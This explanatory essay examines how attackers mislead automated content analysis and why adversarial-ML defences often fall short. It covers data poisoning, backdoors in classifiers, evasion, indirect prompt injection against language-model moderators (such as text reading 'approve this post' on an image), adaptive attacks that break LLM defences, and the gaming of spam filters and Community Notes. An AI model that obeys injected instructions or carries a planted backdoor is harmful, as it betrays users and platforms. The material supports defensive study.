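# Manipulating data to mislead machine content analysis, and why adversarial machine learning handles it poorly

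## How machines analyse content and where the data can be tampered with

Content analysis is the automatic labelling, filtering, matching or ranking of text, images, audio and video. Social networks, email providers, shops and search engines depend on it because people upload far more than staff could review. Much of it uses machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in example data and applies them to new items. The people who supply the items often want a particular result, such as a spammer who wants a message delivered or a seller who wants a product at the top of the page. Some of them tamper with the examples the program learns from or the items it analyses. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies these attacks and how to defend against them.

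The field's early work dealt with email. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues, as well as Lowd and Meek, showed that spammers could alter messages to get past the simple filters of the day. In 2013, groups led by Szegedy and Biggio independently found a general method for computing such alterations. Szegedy's group used it to make neural networks mislabel photographs after changes too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes the field's rapid growth over the following decade to that discovery.

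### One post on its way through a platform

When somebody uploads a photograph with a caption, a large platform can first check whether the photograph matches a known banned image. Comparing files pixel by pixel would be slow and easy to defeat, so platforms reduce each file to a short code, called a hash, and compare the codes. A cryptographic hash changes if a single pixel changes. A perceptual hash should change little after a slight edit, and the operator chooses how different two codes can be and still match, as Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021) explain in *Do You See What I See?*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology.

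That distance is hard to choose. *How enforcement technology works* (Meta, 2022) gives the example of a false headline about public health, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a third image that looks almost the same but has two words changed so that the headline is true. A loose setting removes the true version along with the false one, and a strict setting lets the screenshot through.

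The uploader controls one side of this comparison, and organisations outside the platform contribute to the other, the bank of banned items. YouTube's Content ID takes its reference copies from rights holders, and the companies that share a database of terrorist material each nominate entries for it. Shenkman and colleagues warn of "hash poisoning", in which an attacker constructs a file whose code matches that of an innocent picture and gets the file into the bank, so that the platform blocks the picture. They add that this generally takes some knowledge of the hash function.

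An internal mistake at Meta showed that one bad entry can cause many wrongful removals. A reviewer's wrong decision put a Colombian cartoon about police violence into Meta's bank, and the system then removed many copies of it, including one that a user had posted 16 months earlier. When 215 users appealed, 98% of the appeals succeeded. The cartoon still stayed in the bank until the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took up the case.

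A photograph that matches nothing in the bank still has to get past classifiers, which are models that assign items to categories, such as spam and not spam in an email filter. At Meta, the classifier only makes a prediction, such as whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person. An attacker therefore only needs to bring the prediction below the level that triggers the second system, even if the classifier is not confident that the post is harmless. The attacker also supplies every pixel and word the prediction is based on.

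A good deal of banned material seems to get past moderation without any disguise. Meta says in *How technology detects violations* that, for most kinds of violation, its technology found more than 90% of the content on which Meta took action before any user reported it. That figure leaves out everything that nobody caught. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), outside researchers checked Bluesky, a smaller social network. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 posts that the service had labelled. In 1,000 random posts, however, they found about 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the service had, so it caught about 22%. This estimate is rough, because it depends on the researchers' own judgement and a random thousand probably contains few harmful posts.

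Doubtful cases go to human reviewers. Delays on Bluesky hint at this, as the median "porn" label arrived after 7.1 seconds and the median "rude" label after 8.4 days. Meta (2024) ranks its review queue by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. One reason Meta gave for the ranking is that reviewers once spent most of their time on reported posts, many of them trivial or harmless. Users also influence this stage by reporting and sharing posts.

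Language models are now taking over part of the reviewers' work. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* reported that Meta would cut back on contractors and was testing tools built on large language models. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), from the German news site heise online, later relayed a Financial Times report that such models had already replaced half of all requests for human review. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still make the decisions with the largest consequences, such as those on final appeals against disabled accounts. The change matters for security in a way that error rates do not capture, because a language model might obey the words "approve this post" written across a picture, which a human moderator would not do.

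A post that gets through all this still has to reach an audience, which is the job of a retrieval system. Such a system ranks stored items by how well they match a query, as when a shopper types "red shoes" and gets pictures of red shoes. Many retrieval systems use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent items. Similar items, such as two photographs of the same beach, get similar lists. In X's "For You" feed, the user's history replaces the typed query, according to the description released with the feed's code (X, 2026). One model turns that history into an embedding, another does the same for every post, and the system picks the posts whose embeddings have the largest dot product with the user's.

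A second model then predicts how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + w₁₅ × P(report)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. With invented weights of 1 for a like and −20 for a report, and ignoring other actions, a post with a predicted 5% chance of a like and 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. If the predicted chance of a report rises to 0.25%, the score falls to zero. The January 2026 release of the code did not include the real weights, according to *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI. Outsiders supply almost everything else in this stage: the posts that compete for a place, and the likes, replies and reposts from which the model learned what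 attracts attention.

The final stage is the training data for the next version of the models. Reviewers at Meta mark which policy a post broke, and those marks train the classifiers, as Meta described in *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022). User reports therefore affect Meta's training data indirectly, by influencing which posts reviewers see and label. X has a model that predicts reports, which almost certainly learns from past reports, though the company does not say so explicitly. Email providers can use a click on a "spam" or "not spam" button directly as a label, and organised campaigns against Gmail have tried to exploit this.

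### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. A spammer, for example, might want one advertisement delivered, be able to write any text, and know only which test messages arrived. Vassilev and colleagues group attackers' aims by the property under attack. An attacker may want to make a system unusable, make it give a particular answer, or extract private information from it. Extraction has little to do with misleading content analysis, but for the other two aims it helps to ask who gains from the wrong answer.

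Someone who wants to get banned content through has full control of the item and needs only one version of it to pass. Someone who wants a rival's content removed is in a much weaker position because they can't edit the rival's post. They have to work through reports, training labels or the bank of banned items. Someone who wants to be ranked first may not need the system to mislabel anything. Their item can be legal and correctly described, and the harm is that it ranks above better ones. Where research on image classifiers deals with platforms at all, it mostly covers the first case.

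Researchers often assume that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, in order to test the worst case. Outsiders on a platform usually have only black-box access, meaning that they can see a system's answers but not its internals. For example, a user might upload test pictures from a spare account and watch which ones stay up. Vassilev and colleagues report that black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number for a paid programming interface, but a platform may suspend an account before it makes that many. Attackers can also prepare an attack on a surrogate model, one that they can inspect, and the attack often works on the real target too.

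The usual measure of the outcome is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the wrong answer the attacker wants. The rate depends on which items are counted. If a filter blocks 80 of 100 banned pictures, and editing gets 20 of those 80 through, the success rate is 25%, but 40 of the 100 pictures are now online because the filter had already missed 20.

### The families of attack

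Poisoning means tampering with the data a model is trained on, or with the collection a retrieval system searches. One purpose of poisoning training data is to shift the boundary between two categories so that particular items fall on the other side. The simplest way is to add examples with false labels. If the platform assigns the labels, the attacker has to choose or alter the examples instead, which is harder.

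An attacker may instead plant a backdoor. In 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and gave those images a label they chose. The resulting classifier gave that label to any picture with the patch. A backdoor requires influence over both the training data and the later inputs, and a platform's users routinely supply both.

The remaining purpose of tampering is to make a filter useless. Nelson and colleagues showed in 2008 that a filter trained on spam containing long runs of words from ordinary mail began to block ordinary mail.

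Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, and they list only a handful of documented cases. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than 24 hours of learning from Twitter users. Attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and somebody submitted variants of a piece of ransomware to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify the whole family. All three systems kept learning from what users sent them after release. Content platforms do the same, so poisoning them may be easier than the short list suggests.

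Evasion leaves the model alone and changes the item. The altered input is an adversarial example, and the research version of it comes from an optimisation problem. Given a picture x, a classifier f and a label t that the attacker wants, find the change δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, for instance as the square root of the summed squares of all the changes to pixel values. With access to the model's internals, an attacker can calculate in which direction to nudge each pixel. Text resists this treatment because there is no such thing as a slightly different word, and the altered sentence still has to mean what the attacker wants it to mean. Adversarial training and certified robustness, two of the best-tested defences, usually take a limit on ‖δ‖ as their starting point.

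An attacker can poison a collection by adding an item to the store that a retrieval system searches and making it closely match the queries they want to influence. This requires no retraining, and the system still ranks items as its designers intended. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as indirect prompt injection because their examples concern language models that answer questions from a store of documents. For content analysis, the two are better treated separately, because a photograph planted in an image search index contains no instruction, and the search system may not use a language model.

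Indirect prompt injection, in the strict sense, means placing instructions in content so that a language model reading it follows them. For example, a web page might contain invisible text instructing any AI assistant to recommend a certain shop. This works because language models receive instructions and the content they read through the same channel. The attacker never prompts the model directly, and the person harmed is often the user who asked it an innocent question.

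Of these attacks, evasion by small changes to single images gets special attention in research, but there is some reason to doubt that it is as important in practice. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake sites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. The sample may miss optimised attacks, because these might fool the detector completely, and such pages would not have been marked as uncertain. Still, the finding is what one would expect, since a spammer does not need to keep ‖δ‖ small as long as customers can read the advertisement.

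It would count in favour of current adversarial machine learning research if small, computed changes had fooled a live platform, or if a defence against them had protected one, and against it if attackers had succeeded with crude edits, false reports or planted items. For systems from spam filters to AI search, the question is how much a platform can learn about the people trying to mislead it by measuring robustness to tiny changes in one image.

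## The standard defences and what they guarantee

Robustness tests limit how far an attacker may change a picture, because an attacker with no limit could replace a banned picture with a photograph of a lawn, which a classifier would be right to allow. Researchers call this limit the perturbation budget. Under one common budget, the attacker can change each pixel value by up to a fixed amount, such as 8 levels on the 0-to-255 scale that computers use for each colour. Another limits the total distance between the original and altered pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

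### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to fool it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as a single formula:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y is its correct label and δ is the attacker's change, which must stay within the budget ε. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause on one picture. E averages this over all pictures, and training adjusts the weights θ to make the average as small as possible. With δ fixed at zero, the formula describes ordinary training.

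Suppose the budget is 8 levels and the next training picture shows a cat. The program first changes each pixel value by a random amount within the budget. For every value, it then works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the value by, say, 2 levels in the direction that raises it. A value that was 120 in the original picture must stay between 112 and 128, so the program moves it back to the nearer limit if it goes further. After several rounds, the picture still looks like a cat to a person, but the model may label it a dog. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture, with "cat" as the correct label. With ten rounds, this takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary training step.

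The weak point is the inner maximum, because the program climbs towards a high loss and may miss a higher one elsewhere in the budget. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting the climb from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The final losses for each picture were very close, and they conjectured that no attack using the same kind of information would do much better. The conjecture has held up well. They reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and later tests with stronger attacks put a model from their paper at 44%.

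Those later tests come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard run by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. They test each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also record any lower scores from other people's attacks. The leading CIFAR-10 model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. It labels 93.68% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and 73.71% when the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. An undefended model on the same leaderboard scores 94.78% without the attack and 0% with it. The attack success rate against the leading model is about 21%, counting only the pictures it labelled correctly before the attack.

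This is real progress, though on an easy task. With 100 categories instead of ten, the top model on RobustBench correctly labels 75.22% of unaltered pictures and 42.66% of attacked ones. A platform's classifier has to handle larger pictures and recognise categories, such as harassment, that are much harder to define than "truck".

Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on unaltered inputs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 184 defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the defended models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. They classified 46.7% of pictures correctly under attack with a budget of 4 levels.

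By a rough calculation, the average defended ImageNet model makes fewer mistakes overall than an undefended one only if attackers have altered more than about 15% of the pictures in this way. This assumes that the undefended model gets every altered picture wrong. For the leading CIFAR-10 model, compared with the undefended one above, the threshold is about 1.5%. Platforms don't weigh all mistakes equally, and might accept many false alarms to stop one video of child abuse. Still, 15% seems far above the share of uploads that anyone is likely to have altered by optimisation.

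The protection may not extend to other kinds of change. In the guide to their software, Croce and colleagues test four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures covered with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model labelled 74.4% correctly, and the three adversarially trained models between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training does help on average across the kinds of damage in the collection these pictures come from. But a platform can't assume that a model trained to resist tiny changes will cope better with whatever its users do to their pictures.

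### Attackers who know the defence

A robust accuracy of 73.71% only means that the attacks tried so far failed on that share of the pictures. In adaptive evaluation, the tester knows how the defence works and designs an attack against it. This follows an old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design.

Many defences that looked strong against standard attacks had only hidden the gradient, the slope that shows an attacker which way to nudge each pixel. Rounding the pixel values, for instance, makes the slope zero almost everywhere, so testers used the slope of a smooth approximation instead. Adding random noise changes the slope on every attempt, so they averaged it over many attempts. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues say in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) that a few principles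 like these were enough to break most defences.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a single conference, found that seven relied on hidden gradients, and got past all seven, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences. *AutoDojo* (2026) adds that the inventors of those thirteen had already tried adaptive attacks on them, so people seem to be bad at attacking their own defences even when they know they should.

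RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list also shows this pattern, with four of the published defences keeping less than 2% accuracy under attack. The model now in second place originally scored 75.28%, which would have put it at the top, but an attack adapted to its design lowered the score to 73.10%. Bunzel's comparison still calls it the most robust model, based on the older score. To limit such overestimates, Croce and colleagues generally accept only defences that leave the gradient usable and involve no randomness. This makes the scores more reliable but excludes many proposed defences.

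Defences for language models have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them, some meant to stop users from extracting harmful answers and others to block instructions hidden in content. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. AutoDojo (June 2026) tested ten defences on five models and found that tests with a fixed list of attacks often overstate the protection. Many of the defences were either insecure or made the model considerably less useful.

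For search, *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for systems in which a language model answers from a store of documents. The paper specifies the first layer's detectors in full, including their thresholds, and reports from its own tests that an attacker who has read this specification can defeat that layer.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. A spammer has a limited budget and may lose an account after a few failed attempts. A defence that a well-equipped laboratory can break might therefore still stop most spammers, and a 90% success rate in the laboratory is a poor estimate of how often spammers would succeed.

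*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks have mostly assumed full access to the model. It considers attackers who see only the model's scores and find an adversarial example by trying small changes and keeping those that move the score toward the result they want. Some add-on defences distort the scores slightly to mislead this search, but the paper shows that adaptive attacks can bypass even leading defences of this type.

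*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026) proposes another defence. An attacker can average away random distortion in the scores, so this defence distorts them to push the attacker's search consistently in a wrong direction. It held up better than two earlier defences against two adaptive attacks. But its inventors chose and ran those attacks, and given the history of such defences, the result is weak evidence until somebody else has tried to break it. A platform's users usually can't see the scores anyway, only whether their post stayed up.

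Finding an adapted attack used to require an expert, which gave weak defences some protection. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the paper and code for each of a large set of image defences and asked them to break the defence. A combination of their strongest agents broke 87% of simplified versions written for teaching and 37% of the 51 implementations written for research. The agents ran on 2025 models, so the 37% figure is probably higher by now. Carlini and colleagues also count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that human researchers had already shown to be ineffective.

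### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Certified robustness is an attempt to leave this cycle. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated distance alters the model's answer, however the attacker finds it. The best-known way to get one for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee for this method in its tightest form.

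The method works with any classifier. The program makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, and asks the classifier to label them all. The most frequent label is the answer. Let σ be the strength of the noise (its standard deviation), pA the probability of the most frequent label and pB that of the runner-up. No change to the picture of total distance less than R can then alter the answer, where

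R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The guarantee holds because a small shift of the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. With two categories, Cohen and colleagues work out the classifier for which a shift of length d does the most damage. Even for that classifier, the probability of the original label only falls to

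Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

In the example, a shift of 0.3 can lower the probability from 0.90 to no less than 0.75. The answer can't change until the shift reaches 0.64, where the probability could fall to one half. The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier works, so the method suits networks too large for other kinds of certificate. But without knowing more about the classifier, the radius can't be enlarged, because some classifier with the same probabilities changes its answer just beyond it.

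A distance of 0.64 is very small for a photograph. Take a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for image classifiers, and brighten it by 10 levels out of 255. The picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values, each of which moves by 10/255, so the total distance is

√150,528 × 10/255 ≈ 15.2

That is nearly 24 times the certified radius, and anyone can make the edit on a phone in a second. Brightening the picture by even one level moves it by 1.5. The classifier may well label the brighter picture correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. The full edit also exceeds RobustBench's budget of 8 levels.

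Stronger noise would enlarge the radius but make the picture harder to recognise. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 noisy copies of one picture. Certifying a radius of 15.2 with that many copies would require a σ of 3.8, nearly four times the whole range from black to white, and little of the picture would remain visible. In their 2019 experiments on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3.0. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still described certified distances as typically smaller than changes people can't see.

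Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate measures the distance to the nearest picture that gets a different answer, whether or not the current answer is correct. A classifier that gives every picture the same label would therefore earn a certificate for all of them. A picture that an attacker has already altered can earn one too, in which case the guarantee protects the wrong answer. Researchers avoid this problem because they know the true labels of their test pictures, but a platform has only the uploaded picture.

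The argument is right, but a certificate still sets a minimum on how much the attacker had to change. Suppose an altered picture gets the label "harmless" with a radius of 0.64. The model then labels every picture within 0.64 of it harmless too, so an attacker who started from a picture the model would have caught must have changed it by at least that much. This minimum is small, though, since adjusting the brightness with a slider changes a picture by many times as much.

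Cullen and colleagues also show that a guarantee covers much less when the attacker's changes are limited by a different measure of distance. For a 224-by-224 picture, a radius of 0.64 in total distance covers a change to every pixel value only if each value changes by no more than 0.4 of a level. Such guarantees also usually don't cover rotating a picture or shifting it sideways. The researchers advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, because an attacker who can see the certificates learns where adversarial examples cannot be and can search elsewhere.

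Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate can improve security, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make organisations neglect other precautions, a result they call security theatre. This is a prediction, and they give no example of an organisation that a certificate misled. Their technical points are better supported, and are probably enough to argue against a platform relying on certificates, because few of its attackers need to stay within 0.64 of the original input.

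### The case for studying small changes anyway

A large advantage of research on small changes is that everyone can agree on what counts as success. An attack succeeds if it changes the label while staying within the budget. Schwinn and colleagues contrast this with tests of language models, where judges disagree about whether an answer is harmful and success rates from different papers are hard to compare. They blame the slow progress of the past decade mainly on careless evaluation. They think the field should break its problems into smaller, measurable parts, even if no single part covers everything that matters.

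A budget also makes it easier to catch mistakes in testing. If a larger budget doesn't make an attack more successful, something is wrong with the test. If an image classifier seems to withstand an attacker with no limit, the defence must be obstructing the search for an attack, because that attacker could substitute another picture. Researchers needed such checks to discover that so many of the field's defences didn't work. RobustBench lists further uses that have little to do with attackers, such as making models easier to interpret or to adapt to new tasks.

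An attacker who can make any edit can also make small ones, so a model must do at least as badly against that attacker as it does against small changes. By this argument, the leading model's 73.71% accuracy against small changes is an upper limit on its accuracy against anyone with more freedom.

The argument holds only if the freer attacker can also find the right small changes. Someone who posts banned advertisements may be able to crop, blur and recolour a picture but be unable to compute which pixels to alter slightly. Cropping, blurring and recolouring have beaten commercial filters, so the model's accuracy against that person could be higher or lower than 73.71%. Small-change tests are therefore a good way to find out whether a defence does anything at all, but they don't reliably predict how often uploaders will get past it.

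### Defences against poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons training data can make each example as strange as they like, but they control only a limited number of examples or accounts. Three kinds of defence are common, and each depends on a different assumption about that limit.

Filtering removes suspicious examples before training. A program might discard an email labelled "not spam" if its wording differs greatly from other emails with that label. This works if the poisoned examples are rare and look unusual. An attacker who knows how the filter works can write examples that resemble ordinary mail, and one who supplies enough examples can shift the average that the filter compares emails against. The filter may also discard uncommon but legitimate examples, such as newsletters in a language few of the users read. A small set of examples checked by trusted staff gives the filter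 a more reliable reference point, but staff have to keep it up to date.

Limiting influence means restricting what bad examples can do once they get through. A provider might count at most five labels a week from each account, or cap how far any one example can move the weights in a training step. The label cap assumes that separate accounts belong to separate people. If one person runs 10,000 accounts, a cap of five labels still allows 50,000 a week. The cap therefore depends on how well the provider can detect fake accounts, which is a problem outside machine learning.

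The third approach guarantees that each example an attacker adds can affect only one of many models. The provider splits the training data into, say, 100 separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every new item. The provider must assign examples to parts by content, not order of arrival, so that adding one doesn't move the others. If 70 models vote that an email is spam and 30 that it isn't, 19 poisoned examples can do no more than narrow the vote to 51 to 49, whatever they contain, but 20 might force a tie.

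Each model is likely to be less accurate because it learns from only 1% of the data. The guarantee also applies to each email separately, and an email with a vote of 52 to 48 is safe against only one poisoned example. If all of an account's examples were assigned to the same part, the guarantee would count poisoning accounts instead of poisoned examples. That suits a platform better, but it again depends on spotting people who run many accounts.

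Later attacks have also regularly broken published defences against poisoning and backdoors, according to Nasr and colleagues. Backdoors are particularly hard to notice because the model behaves normally on every test picture that lacks the attacker's patch. Cleverer attacks can't break the voting guarantee, because it depends on counting, but it doesn't hold when attackers contribute more examples than the count allows, and Gmail's attackers sent millions.

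## False user reports and the training of spam filters

SpamBayes is a free email filter that learns by counting words in messages already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) chose it as a target for poisoning because it relied on machine learning alone and people had downloaded it more than 700,000 times. Its arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand, and an attacker can damage the filter even if every training message is labeled correctly.

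### How SpamBayes scores a word

For each word, SpamBayes computes

P = N_H·n_S / (N_H·n_S + N_S·n_H)

Here N_H and N_S are the numbers of legitimate and spam messages in the training data (H stands for "ham", a nickname for legitimate mail), and n_H and n_S are how many of each contain the word. A score near 0 points to legitimate mail and a score near 1 to spam.

Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "quarterly" appears in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages. Its score is

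5,000 × 5 / (5,000 × 5 + 5,000 × 50) ≈ 0.09

An attacker now sends 100 junk messages that contain "quarterly", and the recipient correctly marks them all as spam. N_S rises to 5,100 and n_S to 105, so the score becomes

5,000 × 105 / (5,000 × 105 + 5,100 × 50) ≈ 0.67

The word now counts as evidence of spam, although legitimate senders use it as before. The scores of rare words change even more. For example, the score of a surname that had appeared in two legitimate messages and no spam would rise from 0 to 0.98.

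SpamBayes blends each word's score with a starting value so that one or two messages can't determine the result. If n messages contain a word with score P, the blended score is (s·x + n·P)/(s + n), where x is the starting value and s is its weight. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, however, blending lowers the new score of "quarterly" by only about 0.001, because 155 messages now contain the word.

To judge a message, the filter combines the word scores furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, into a total between 0 and 1. By default, it labels the message legitimate if the total is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. An attacker who wants to block somebody's mail benefits even from an "unsure" label, since many email programs move such messages out of the inbox.

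### Attacks with correctly labelled spam

In the attack Nelson and colleagues studied, the attacker could write any text in the body of an email but could not choose its headers or its label, and the victim always trained on the attack emails as spam. Raising a word's spam score never lowers a message's total score, so the most damaging email contains every word that legitimate mail might use.

The researchers approximated this with an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and common misspellings. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a collection based on the mail of the energy company Enron. After they added 101 emails containing the Usenet words, about 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. People who lose a third of their legitimate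 mail will probably switch the filter off and then receive all the spam.

The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. The 204 attack emails in the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as the original 10,000 emails combined, so each attack email was more than 300 times as long as an average original one. A length limit would catch these. The attacker could spread the words over more emails, but would then need more than 1% of the messages. Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adapt to such checks but did not test this.

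Their other attack blocked one chosen email. A company competing for a contract might send the customer spam containing a rival's name, products and staff, so that the filter hides the rival's bid. The researchers added 300 attack emails to 5,000 ordinary ones. (They call this 16% of the original number, but it is 6%, so one of the figures is probably a mistake.) When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the filter changed its classification in 60% of cases, though this was 12 of only 20 target emails. Partial knowledge is enough because the spam scores of the guessed words rise sharply while those of the other words fall only slightly.

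Nelson and colleagues also tried two defences. One tests each email before the filter learns from it. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, trains another on the same 20 plus the new email, and compares their mistakes on 50 further messages. It repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the email if it causes too many extra mistakes. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, whereas ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. With a cut-off between those numbers, the test rejected every dictionary email and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

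Justin Mason suggested on the SpamBayes mailing list that this defence might be worth implementing. Van Gasse (2008) replied, in *interesting paper*, that training the filter by hand already involved something like it. But the test could not detect the attack on one chosen email, because that attack harms a message that has not yet arrived and may leave the 50 test messages unaffected.

The other defence adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still tend to score higher. The filter trains on half the data and uses the scores of the other half to choose new thresholds. With this defence, no legitimate mail went to the spam folder, but the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the data. A user would still have had to sort most of the spam by hand.

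Researchers still study attacks on single words. The experiments in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) made a text-message filter treat words such as "send" as innocent, mostly by deleting spam that contained the word and duplicating legitimate messages that did. This method requires access to the stored training data, which a spammer rarely has.

### Campaigns to mark spam as "not spam"

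Spammers can manipulate a large email provider's filter more easily, because it learns from users' clicks on "spam" and "not spam", and anyone can open an account. Under SpamBayes's scoring, a word that appears in 500 of 5,000 spam messages and 5 of 5,000 legitimate ones scores 0.99. If spammers get 500 more messages containing the word into the training data as "not spam", its score falls to 0.52, which gives the filter almost no evidence either way.

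Spammers were using this method by 2010, when Microsoft sued an alleged spammer over mail to users of its Hotmail service, according to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010). An associate of the accused had argued that the messages weren't spam because many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. Those users' accounts were believed to have been created to do this.

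Other spammers took over existing accounts. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found 1.1 million accounts that appeared to be compromised and voting "not spam" on incoming spam. These votes let spammers keep using the same internet addresses for longer. The detection method used in the study wrongly flagged 0.17% of legitimate accounts.

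Gmail faced the same tactic. Elie Bursztein, who works on protection against abuse at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that attackers try to poison a live system, and they presumably wouldn't keep doing it if they thought it useless. But Google published no measure of the damage, such as how much more spam reached inboxes, so the campaigns may have failed completely.

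### False complaints against legitimate content

A "not spam" campaign tries to change what the filter learns so that the attacker's own messages get through, whereas a false complaint targets somebody else's legitimate content. False complaints can succeed without retraining the filter if the platform hides or demotes whatever enough people report. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponisation and lists revenge and harming competitors among its motives. In 2017, for example, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. Political campaigns do something similar when they report a public figure's posts or account en masse, which *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) lists as "DDoS 2.0", after attacks that overload a server with requests.

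Bursztein advises platforms always to assess whether complaints are authentic and combine them with other evidence before imposing a penalty based on them. Platforms also should not assume that the owner of a post bought its fake likes, because attackers sometimes promote innocent people's content to get it penalised.

X's Community Notes goes further by looking at who agrees with whom. Users propose notes that correct misleading posts, and other users rate them. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The core of the system predicts each rating as

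rating = average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

and fits these numbers to all past ratings. If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for its support and the quality score stays low. X publishes the note when its quality score passes a threshold, typically 0.40.

However, an account's "viewpoint" comes from its rating history, and one group can deliberately build accounts with different histories. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, simulated 100 such accounts, each rating 100 existing notes, and spread them over most of the range of viewpoints. When accounts like these agree on a note, the formula treats it as agreement between people with opposing viewpoints. Fewer than 10 coordinated ratings could have moved as many as 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. In some cases, even a "not helpful"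 rating raises a note's quality score.

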